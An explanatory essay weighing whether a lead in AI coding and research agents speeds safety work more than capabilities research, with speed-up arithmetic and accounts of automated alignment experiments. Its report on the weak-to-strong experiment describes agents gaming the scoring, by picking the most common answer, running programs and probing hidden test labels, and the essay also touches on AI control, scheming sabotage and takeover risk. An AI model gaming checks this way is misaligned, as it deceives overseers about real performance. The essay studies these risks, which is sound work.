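# Is a lead in AI coding and research agents justified because it speeds up safety work?

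## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI company has a *domain lead* when it has the best system in one category of skill, such as programming, whether or not it leads in others. Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI defend a domain lead in coding and agentic research, meaning research that an AI system does over many steps with little supervision. They reason that a company with the best agents can use AI for safety work sooner. Critics answer that the same skills also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and may speed it up more than safety work.

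A coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes, runs and corrects code by itself. The same agent can be used for both alignment research and capabilities research. *Alignment research* is work meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. For example, a researcher might have the agent build a test with two hundred simulated office scenes in which a model could gain something by lying, and a script that counts how often it lies. *Capabilities research* is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. For example, a colleague might have the agent rewrite part of a training program so that the company's next model costs less to train. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes agents that ran a safety experiment from hypothesis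 to result. It also describes a routine test in which each new model has to make a small training program run faster.

Both jobs are part of *AI R&D*, the engineering and research that developers do to build new AI systems. Defenders of a lead usually also have *security work* in mind, which means finding and repairing software flaws, and protecting AI developers' own models and systems from theft or misuse. Safety work consists of alignment research and security work. It overlaps with capabilities research, though. For example, a method for catching a model's mistakes also gives developers something new to train against, and the resulting model may be better at everything. A *capabilities externality* is progress in general capability that safety-motivated work causes as a side effect.

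### From whole technologies to single skills

The idea behind the dispute is *differential development*, which means changing the order or relative speed of technologies so that protective ones arrive before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it "differential technological development" in 2002, in a passage that Nielsen (2024) reproduces and annotates in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom doubted that bans would work, because a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built somewhere, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought people could influence how fast each technology comes, and perhaps in what order. So he recommended holding back the use of dangerous technologies and speeding up the use of beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that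 meant speeding up vaccines, sensors and diagnostics and delaying germ weapons as long as possible.

Bostrom added that developments helping offence and defence equally are neutral for security unless responsible countries make them. In that case they are an advantage, because they widen those countries' technological superiority over possible enemies. Applied to companies instead of countries, this is close to the case for letting a careful laboratory lead in coding agents, which help both sides. On this reasoning, the advantage comes entirely from who holds the lead.

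Nielsen, a physicist, doubts that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. A missile shield looks defensive, yet many analysts thought the one the US proposed in the 1980s would make a first strike more likely. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is also hard to classify. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies to promote, partly because it would shorten the dangerous gap between destructive nanotechnology and defences against it. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped offence more than defence. The same objection can be made to coding agents, which would make the situation worse if they helped capabilities research more than safety work.

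Later writers extended the idea beyond technology. The EA Forum's *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as hastening risk-reducing progress and delaying risk-increasing progress of any kind. The wider definition suits AI better, since a coding agent is a single technology with two uses and nobody can delay only the dangerous one. One has to separate risk-reducing from risk-increasing progress more finely, by skill or by task.

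Jan Leike made such a division in 2023, when he co-led OpenAI's team working on how to align superintelligence. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said that many of an alignment researcher's tasks look like ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. Other tasks are peculiar to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight of AI, or how to make progress in understanding what happens inside a model. Leike expected the field at large to automate the engineering, while the team's "job of differentially accelerating alignment progress" would be to automate the tasks peculiar to alignment. Coding is part of the engineering, so Leike, who did most to popularise automated alignment research, did not at that time look to coding for the differential gain.

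### Four premises, and a weak and a strong claim

Written out, the argument for a lead runs like this:

1. Safety work is short of skilled labour.
2. Coding and research agents can supply much of that labour.
3. A safety-minded developer that leads in such agents gets the labour earlier than it otherwise would, or uses it better than another leader would.
4. Safety work gains more from the labour than capabilities research does.

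If all four premises hold, a careful developer's lead in coding and research agents counts as differential development. The first three alone support only the *weak claim*, that the lead helps safety. The *strong claim*, that the lead helps safety more than it helps capabilities, requires premise 4.

An invented example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose that a piece of alignment research would take twelve months without agents, and that the model that needs it would take eighteen. The research would be finished six months before the model. If everyone at the company then gets agents that make alignment research three times as fast and capabilities research five times as fast, the research takes four months and the model takes 3.6. The first three premises are all true, because safety work was short of labour, the agents supplied it, and a careful developer got it early. Yet the model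 now arrives about twelve days before the research that was meant to make it safe. The *speed-up ratio* is the factor by which AI speeds up safety work divided by the factor by which it speeds up capabilities research. A ratio above 1 favours safety, and in this example it is three fifths.

The weak claim can sometimes be enough without the strong one. If rivals would have advanced capabilities just as fast without the careful developer's lead, then the lead doesn't speed up capabilities overall, and any help to safety is a net gain. Supporting this argument requires evidence about rivals. A developer could also favor safety work by rule, for instance with a *waiting period*, a time after a new model is trained during which staff may not use it for capabilities research. The differential effect would then come from the rule, which any company with good enough agents could adopt, whether or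 not it was ahead.

### From Leike's proposal to Carlsmith's two loops

The premises about labour come from a proposal Leike made in 2022. He argued that alignment research had more promising projects than people to pursue them. He suggested that researchers stop trying to solve the whole problem themselves and instead build an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He called this a minimum viable product for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest version worth releasing. Such a system is now often called an *automated alignment researcher*, meaning an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help. A company could use such agents to turn money and computing power into alignment progress. Its staff would not need to come up with the new ideas themselves if they could recognise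 good ones, which Leike thought was much easier.

Leike recognised from the start that a system similar to one for automating alignment research could speed up AI progress more than alignment, because most of the time spent on empirical alignment research looks like ordinary machine-learning research. He answered that developers would very likely automate machine-learning research anyway once models were good enough, so work on automating alignment research need not change the overall pace. This seems a fair defence of an alignment researcher who uses existing agents, but it is a poor defence of a company that spends heavily to have the best coding agent first, since that company is helping to bring about the automation.

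By 2023 OpenAI had promised the plan a fifth of the computing power it had secured and had set a four-year deadline. Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to take over 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks in alignment research. The figure is so high because the work left to people limits how much total output can rise. If people still do half of the work at the same speed as before, output can at most double, but if they do only one task in a hundred, it can rise up to a hundredfold.

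The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the proposal in a wider context in a 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In the *AI capability feedback loop*, AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems then do that research better. This is *recursive self-improvement*, and its extreme case is full automation. In the *AI safety feedback loop*, people use AI labour they have reason to trust to improve alignment methods, ways of judging risk, and society's ability to hold back AI development. That progress makes it safe to use somewhat more capable AI for the next round of safety work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it. If alignment research has to wait for human labour and capabilities research does not, he expects people to lose control of AI unless developers hold back a great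 deal and for a long time.

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a period of AI development in which systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but unable to overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. If the world can manage only a limited slowdown, he thinks there is a case for saving it for this period, when AI systems could give powerful help with safety work during the extra months. He is far from sure that the period exists, because any system capable enough to help that much may also be capable enough to overpower humanity. Progress may also be too fast for anyone to make use of the period, or people may fail to get good safety work out of systems that could do it. He also grants that a plan to race to the edge of danger and slow down only at the last moment deserves suspicion.

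Carlsmith's reasoning is a strong case for using AI labour on safety, but a weaker one for being ahead. He says that safety work must benefit from AI labour "in a comparable way" to capabilities research, but premise 4 requires safety work to benefit more. He likens his idea to d/acc, a programme for favouring defensive technologies set out in 2023 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The two are alike in that people direct the new labour into the safety loop in preference to the capability loop, which doesn't require them to own the best agents.

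Automated alignment research also need not be a *handoff*, in which people let AI systems take over most safety research and the decisions that go with it. Carlsmith points out in a companion essay that humans could keep checking the work of even superhuman alignment researchers and step in only when they saw a problem.

### Who holds which premise

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that safety research is short of labour, but people disagree about whether AI can relieve the shortage. Carlsmith understands the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, to believe that ordinary human researchers will not be enough and that AI will be either unhelpful or unsafe until somebody makes radical progress on alignment. On his reading, they would look to enhanced human minds for that progress, with something like a sustained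 global pause in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that achieving very low risk would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, gives the most direct testimony for premise 2. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was producing almost all research code, whereas people had written most of it by hand a year earlier. Claude also did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model said and did in a test. A footnote adds that in an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager willing to give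 up at most a tenth of the team values the tools at about an 11 per cent increase in output per person, and one willing to give up at most a quarter values them at about a one-third increase. The managers found the tools useful, but much less so than "almost all research code" might suggest, presumably because writing code was never most of the job. Anthropic has since reported stronger results, including agents that found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure.

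Leike also concedes that his team had made little progress on hard *fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria of success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. The opposite is a *crisp task*, such as making a program pass its tests. Leike considers alignment research as a whole a fuzzy task, but he thinks researchers can make many parts of it measurable.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice more strongly, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. His argument concerns the leader's influence over rivals. It doesn't support premise 3, because whether the leader's own safety researchers get better help, or get it sooner, is a separate question.

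Premise 4 has the fewest defenders. Leike comes closest to arguing for it. He told Filan that if both communities benefit equally from automation, alignment benefits more because it is smaller. Whether this works depends on what "equally" means. With 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, agents that double everyone's output would let the groups do the work of 200 and 2,000 people, and alignment's share of the total would stay the same. If each group instead received agents that do the work of 500 people, the totals would be 600 and 1,500, and alignment's share would rise from about 9% to 29%. Leike's conclusion follows in the second case. But companies do not automatically give both groups equal computing power. Someone has to decide to do so, and safety's advantage then comes from that decision rather than from the agents' skill, the source given in premise 4.

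### Whether a laboratory has made the argument

People most naturally attribute the argument to Anthropic, because it sells a leading coding agent and presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. Anthropic has said that it aims to accelerate safety work differentially, but it claims less in what it has published about coding agents. *When AI builds itself* documents how much faster the company now develops AI, includes a safety project among its examples, and says it would be good to have the option of slowing down so that alignment research and society can keep up, but it does not argue that a lead in coding favours safety. In its report on automated alignment research, Anthropic says the purpose of the work is "to let safety research keep pace", which means a speed-up ratio of about 1.

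Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained the company's focus on coding by calling it the "first step in which you will see AI research itself being accelerated" and the most important leading indicator of what models can do (quoted by the consulting firm Global Advisors). The remark doesn't mention safety. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) attributed several months of much faster progress mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and asked for a slower pace so that risk prevention could keep up. Someone who believes premise 4 could still ask for that, since even a favourable ratio can leave too little time. But the request fits better with the fear that capabilities research has been gaining at least as much as safety work.

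No laboratory appears to have publicly combined the four premises to defend its lead in coding. The full argument is a reconstruction that joins the case Leike and Carlsmith make for automating safety research to something like Bostrom's exception for responsible leaders. It also compares two speed-ups, a comparison Anthropic does not make in the statements above.

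## When a shared skill helps safety more than capabilities

Premise 4, that safety work gains more from agents than capabilities research does, depends partly on how much of each job the agents can take over. Computer engineers have had a formula for this since 1967, when Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains from running on many processors at once. If a share *p* of a job goes *m* times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

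1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*m*)

If agents do a share *p* of a year-long job *m* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes 1 − *p* + *p*/*m* years. However fast the agents become, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *p*). Leike's target of 99 per cent reflects this limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula, originally used for processors, to AI agents. Routine subtasks correspond to the work that processors can share, and the novel parts of a project, which wait for human thought, correspond to the rest. Anthropic has already run into the limit, because its agents write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

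### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose agents can do half of safety work and four fifths of capabilities research, and do it ten times as fast as people. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they are only for illustration. Safety work would then speed up by a factor of 1.82 and capabilities research by 3.57, so the speed-up ratio of safety to capabilities would be 0.51.

The ratio determines how much safety work researchers can finish before AI reaches a dangerous level. If capabilities research would have reached that level in ten years at its old pace, it now gets there in 2.8. In that time, safety researchers working at 1.82 times their old pace finish what would once have taken them 5.1 years, compared with ten years' worth of work without agents. The agents have roughly halved the finished safety work, even though they made every safety researcher faster. If the shares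 are reversed, so that agents can do four fifths of safety work and half of capabilities research, the ratio is 1.96. The dangerous level then arrives after 5.5 years, by which time safety researchers have done 19.6 years' worth of work.

Legislation and treaties are different, because agents can do little to speed them up. The time available for them shrinks in proportion to the capabilities speed-up, whatever the ratio is. A parliament that would have had ten years to act has 2.8 years in the unfavourable case and 5.5 in the favourable one. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence cannot make an election happen before the date a constitution sets. Physical defences are also hard to speed up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by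 itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Someone who thinks safety depends mainly on laws and physical defences can therefore accept premise 4 and still oppose faster agents.

### Share, allocation and effect on the field

The outcome depends on what share of each kind of work agents can do, how much AI labour each kind receives, and how much one developer's lead speeds up the whole field. The table varies these one at a time.

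| Assumption | Safety speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do half of safety work and four fifths of capabilities research, ten times as fast as people | 1.82 | 3.57 | 0.51 |
| The same, with the shares swapped | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.96 |
| Original shares, with more AI labour for safety (*m* = 20) and less for capabilities (*m* = 5) | 1.90 | 2.78 | 0.69 |
| Original shares, but the lead speeds up the whole field by only 1.1 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.65 |

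The share of safety work that agents can do matters most. Giving safety researchers four times as much AI labour as their capabilities colleagues raises the ratio only from 0.51 to 0.69, and nearly all of that improvement comes from capabilities researchers having fewer agents. If safety gets twice the agents and capabilities research keeps all of its own, the ratio rises only to 0.53. Half of safety work is waiting for people, so extra agents soon have little left to speed up. A developer could match the gain from the whole reallocation by enabling agents to do two thirds of safety work instead of half.

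If the shares stay fixed, faster agents make this problem worse. As *m* grows, the ratio approaches the human share of capabilities research divided by the human share of safety work, which is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, separates two kinds of progress that a lead in agents might bring. Agents that need less compute supply more labour from the same chips, which corresponds to a higher *m*. More capable agents can do more kinds of task, which raises *p* and therefore the ceiling, but this adds no labour and spreads the existing chips over more tasks. If the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually determine the overall pace of research. So a lead in coding would favour safety if the added skill let agents take over a larger additional share of safety work than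 of capabilities research, but not if it only made both teams' existing agents faster.

Safety's share of the benefit depends on the kind of safety work, and *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* suggests that the main factor is how empirical or conceptual the work is. The post describes the research it discusses as more conceptual than most safety research, and so predicts larger speed-ups elsewhere in the field. But it doesn't support pushing capabilities hard until AI is extremely useful for alignment and then stopping, because development with more momentum would take longer to stop.

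Research may not have a fixed list of tasks, and people may use agents to take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* presents this idea, known as Gustafson's law, as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law. Suppose people in both fields spend their time as before while the agents do ten times as much of the routine part. Safety teams then produce 5.5 times their old volume (0.5 + 0.5 × 10) and capabilities teams 8.2 times theirs, a ratio of 0.67. That is better for safety than the 0.51 for a fixed list of tasks, but the calculation counts the thousandth routine experiment as worth as much as the first.

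The last row of the table, in which rivals would have advanced almost as fast anyway, is the most favorable to a lead, but it overstates the benefit because it counts all the help that safety researchers get from agents, including help that slightly worse agents would have given them. Suppose that without its lead the developer would have used agents that work five times as fast as people instead of ten. Its safety work would still have sped up by a factor of 1.67, so the lead contributes a further factor of only 1.09, slightly less than the 1.1 it contributes to capabilities. If the next-best agents were eight times as fast as people, the lead would contribute a factor of 1.02 to safety, and the ratio of safety to capabilities would be 0.93. The weak claim still holds after this correction, because the lead helps safety researchers a little. The argument from inevitable rivals holds only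 if the best agents are far enough ahead of the next best for the safety benefit to outweigh whatever the leader adds to everyone's pace.

### Why computing power may decide the matter

Amdahl's formula covers only labour. Research also takes computing power for experiments, which agents can't supply. If a capabilities team already has more ideas than it has chips to test, a thousand extra agents would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested. A safety team that can test its ideas on small models, or on paper, would gain more from the same agents.

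In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss preparing AI systems for a handoff. They expect added thinking, relative to added computing power, to help this work more than it helps capabilities research. If so, the burden of safety work should fall as AI makes thinking abundant while chips stay scarce.

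Another Redwood Research essay, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, estimates that the rate of progress in AI algorithms is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If a company's staff worked four times as fast with no more chips for experiments, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Overall AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast, because roughly a third of it comes from using more computing power in training runs.

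With these estimates, the capabilities researchers' labour speed-up of 3.57 in the invented example becomes a speed-up of 2.01 for algorithms and 1.68 for AI progress overall. If safety work needed no extra computing power, it would keep its full speed-up of 1.82, and the ratio of safety's speed-up to that of capabilities would rise from 0.51 to 1.08. But if safety's exponent for labour were 0.8 instead of 1, its speed-up would be 1.61 and the ratio 0.96. For capabilities, Redwood Research finds any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. If safety kept its 1.82, those two values would give ratios of 1.39 and 0.93. Whether safety gains more than capabilities therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

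Once AI can do nearly all of both kinds of work, the share left to humans no longer matters much, and computing power matters even more. With ten times the labour and exponents of 0.8 for safety and 0.55 for algorithms, the speedup in safety work would be 1.8 times the speedup in algorithmic progress. This case is the closest to the one Greenblatt and Stastny discuss. Today's coding agents fit their expectation less well because they leave much of safety work to people.

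There are other reasons for caution. The expectation concerns what Greenblatt and Stastny call "deference-goodness", meaning how well AI systems handle the important, hard-to-check tasks that people would hand over, beyond their general ability. It leaves out work that is useful only for making serious misalignment less likely, which is a large part of what most people mean by alignment research. Greenblatt and Stastny offer no measurements for the expectation, and they allow that keeping AI fit for a handoff could take ten times as much effort as making it more capable. Safety agents also need chips. Anthropic observes that executing research now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power. If the safety team has to compete for chips, a shortage slows its work too.

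Not all capabilities research depends on large experiments, either. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who was then studying the pace of AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, said that some improvements, such as better prompting, fine-tuning and tool use, come mainly from clever people thinking. Some of these improve performance in a given domain more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and abundant AI labour could speed them up a great deal. Davidson often heard economists argue that other bottlenecks would limit any acceleration. In an extreme version of this view, the limit is two or three times, however much thinking is added. He thought the shortage of computing power for experiments was the best objection to much faster progress, but not a decisive one.

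Later work hasn't settled the question. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not set off an intelligence explosion (a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress) if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments must grow that way, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, considers whether shortages of data, computing power or experiments might stall an acceleration, and doesn't find the evidence overwhelming for any of them. A defense of premise 4 based on scarce chips therefore depends on a bottleneck that may not last.

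### Wehner's forecast of which research speeds up first

Jan Wehner compared the two kinds of research area by area. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, he asked in what order different areas would become ten times as fast as today thanks to AI. He chose five areas of safety research:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- alignment theory;
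- scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI that outperforms them;
- AI control, meaning ways to use AI safely even if it is working against its users;
- tests for dangerous capabilities.

The five capabilities areas were pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, training efficiency and agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act as an agent).

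Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 meaning easiest to speed up. He based his scores on skimming papers and reading AI-written reports on daily work in each area. He then averaged his scores with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own more weight, and combined the factors in a weighted sum. The averages below come from his scores for the individual areas.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
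|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| **Weighted result** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

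Wehner concludes that most capabilities areas will reach the tenfold speed-up first. Agent scaffolding scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. But the capabilities and safety scores overlap. Pre-training algorithms need so much computing power that they scored 5.37, below interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

The scores support Greenblatt and Stastny's expectation about computing power, but they also suggest that poor feedback more than cancels safety's advantage. The two totals would be equal if Wehner had given computing power a weight of about 5.4, more than twice what he gave it, or if safety's average for feedback rose from 3.4 to 7.7, slightly above that of capabilities research. The difference in computing needs is also less clear between individual areas than between the averages. Agent scaffolding, a capabilities area close to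 what a company improves when it works on coding agents, scored 6.6 on that factor, while scalable oversight, a safety area, scored 6.8.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to give it little weight. Its result is a ranking, so dividing 5.21 by 6.45 doesn't give a speed-up ratio. He left out partial automation, human bottlenecks and researchers moving between areas. He also notes that a general advance in AI might speed up everything at nearly the same time, which would make the order matter less.

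Readers raised two objections that favour safety. One reader argued that capabilities researchers will lose some of their good feedback as AI improves. To find out whether a new method helps an agent with week-long tasks, they must run such tasks or find a quicker substitute, whereas many safety tests can stay short. Research on training efficiency and pre-training would not be affected, since it already has simple measures. Ben West pointed out that some safety work benefits from quantity. For example, a large collection of mediocre attempts to plant a back door in software is useful for control research, while a large collection of mediocre ideas for pre-training is not. Wehner accepted the point but did not think it would change his conclusion.

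### How the required safety effort changes as AI improves

A ratio below 1 is more dangerous at some times than at others. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term *safety tax* for how much people must invest in safety, relative to capability, to stay safe. Progress in most technologies does little to change people's ability to make that investment. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do more research or negotiate treaties. AI can help with both, so earlier AI systems affect how hard it is to make later ones safe. On this account, the safety tax rises if people learn to automate capabilities research faster than safety research, and falls if they automate safety research first.

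The tax falls as the speed-up ratio rises. Suppose, for illustration, that safety requires one unit of safety research for every five units of capabilities research. If AI speeds up both equally, a company has to spend 20 per cent as much on safety as on capabilities. At a ratio of 0.51 it has to spend 39 per cent as much, and at 1.96 only 10 per cent.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, because AI is then already very dangerous and alignment methods are still immature. He thinks systems about as clever as people pose a limited risk to humanity's survival, since they would find it hard to build an independent base of power or run a leading laboratory in secret. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment.

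Automation of one field is most likely to get far ahead of another during this same middle period. Before then, people do the automating, and they are too slow to open up a large gap. Afterwards, AI can automate nearly everything, and the balance depends mainly on where people direct the computing power. Cotton-Barratt expects capabilities research to have the edge in the middle period, because it is easier to measure and because good safety work may require philosophical judgement. He suspects that the advantage of easy measurement will fade once AI understands a field well enough to judge the quality of work in it. He is not very confident in any of this. One reader doubted that AI would develop philosophical competence on schedule, and gave superintelligence only a 30 or 40 per cent chance of having it by default.

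If Cotton-Barratt is right about the timing, a favourable ratio with today's coding agents would be welcome but not enough to justify a lead. The ratio would have to stay favourable as AI passed human ability, when the tax would be highest. A lead now could still help if safety researchers used it to prepare methods for that period, or if AI made it easier before then for companies and governments to agree on a slower pace.

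Developers could measure how much AI currently speeds up safety work relative to capabilities work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) said it was unclear whether AI raised safety teams' productivity as much as other teams'. The paper recommends that companies survey both groups regularly and compare AI's progress on safety tasks with its progress on capabilities tasks. Randomised trials could make the same comparison more reliably, but they would cost more. Most existing tests cover software engineering, which both fields need, so they provide little information about tasks specific to safety research.

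## What AI agents have achieved in alignment research

Since early 2026, several groups have had agents work directly on alignment problems and scored the results. These experiments are the best evidence for premise 2, that agents can supply much of the labour that safety work lacks. The experiments don't settle premise 4, because none of them measured how much the same agents would have sped up capabilities research.

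### A weak teacher for a strong student

The best-known of these experiments addresses a problem that developers expect to face later. They now train models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. Once models know much more than their judges, those judgements will often be wrong, and models trained on them may learn the mistakes. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by replacing the people with a weak AI model. The weak model labels training examples, making many errors, and a stronger model learns from the labels. This method, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, succeeds to the extent that the stronger model ends up better than the weak one.

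The score for a training method is the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. In a made-up example, the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time with correct labels. A student that is right 65 per cent of the time has recovered a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25.

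Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and the best scored 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

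The experiment shows that agents can take a research problem from first idea to finished result, and get further than two specialists did in a week. But these figures aren't enough to calculate a speed-up factor for safety research, because nobody knows how long the specialists would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they would have reached it at all. If they worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total.

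Nearly everything the agents did required programming. They wrote training code, tested ideas with little compute before starting a full run, and had the logs to work out why a run had failed. They also came up with the methods. One method, which scored 0.93, looks inside the strong model for a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones, then trains mainly on the labels that agree with the pattern. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail.

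People, however, had chosen the problem and built the datasets and the scoring. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' score. But agents that had to follow a fixed research procedure did worse than agents that planned their own work.

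People also had to check the results for cheating. On a math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but agents ran the program to find out. Other agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found another.

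Wen and colleagues used the chat task for their main result because it was harder to game. Even there, agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The methods' scores on tasks the agents had not developed them for are a better guide. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice what the researchers' methods achieved there. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

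Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the original report identifies it as one that scored 0.78, so the best method seems not to have been tried at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect their setup was to blame, because it asked the model only for a one-letter preference between two replies, without any reasoning. The trial is therefore weak evidence in either direction. It also illustrates a capabilities externality, because success would have given Anthropic a better predictor of which replies people find helpful, and that is as useful for making a product more attractive as for making it safer.

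### Ten alignment failures and a leaderboard

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour for which researchers already had benchmarks (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026).

Four of the ten failures concern truthfulness: deception, hallucination (here, making claims that a supplied document does not support), concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two involve attacks on the model: jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past the model's refusals, and prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model is processing. The other four are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, and reward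 hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

The agents worked on one failure at a time, in a loop:

1. Four "librarian" agents survey the published methods and write a short recipe for each.
2. Five research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the leaderboard and search the web. Each picks a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
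3. A monitoring agent reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the answers of a more capable model, and a further monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
4. The research agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns only the scores, so the research agent never sees a test question.
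6. The agent posts its result and code to a shared forum and leaderboard, then starts again in a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has tried.

A run lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods. Like Anthropic's routine training-speed test, the loop gives agents a fixed target and lets them work towards it by writing code.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap has an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall, so agents could not succeed by working on the easiest benchmark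 alone.

When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method covered 70.9 per cent of the distance there, but 2 per cent and minus 11.9 per cent on two benchmarks the agents had not worked on. So the people who selected a varied set of benchmarks contributed a great deal to the methods' success. They also read roughly 25 test items and 25 model answers for each candidate benchmark before including it.

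With the full sets, the best methods covered between 26 and 96 per cent of the distance, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. Petri is the more demanding check because nobody selected methods by their Petri scores.

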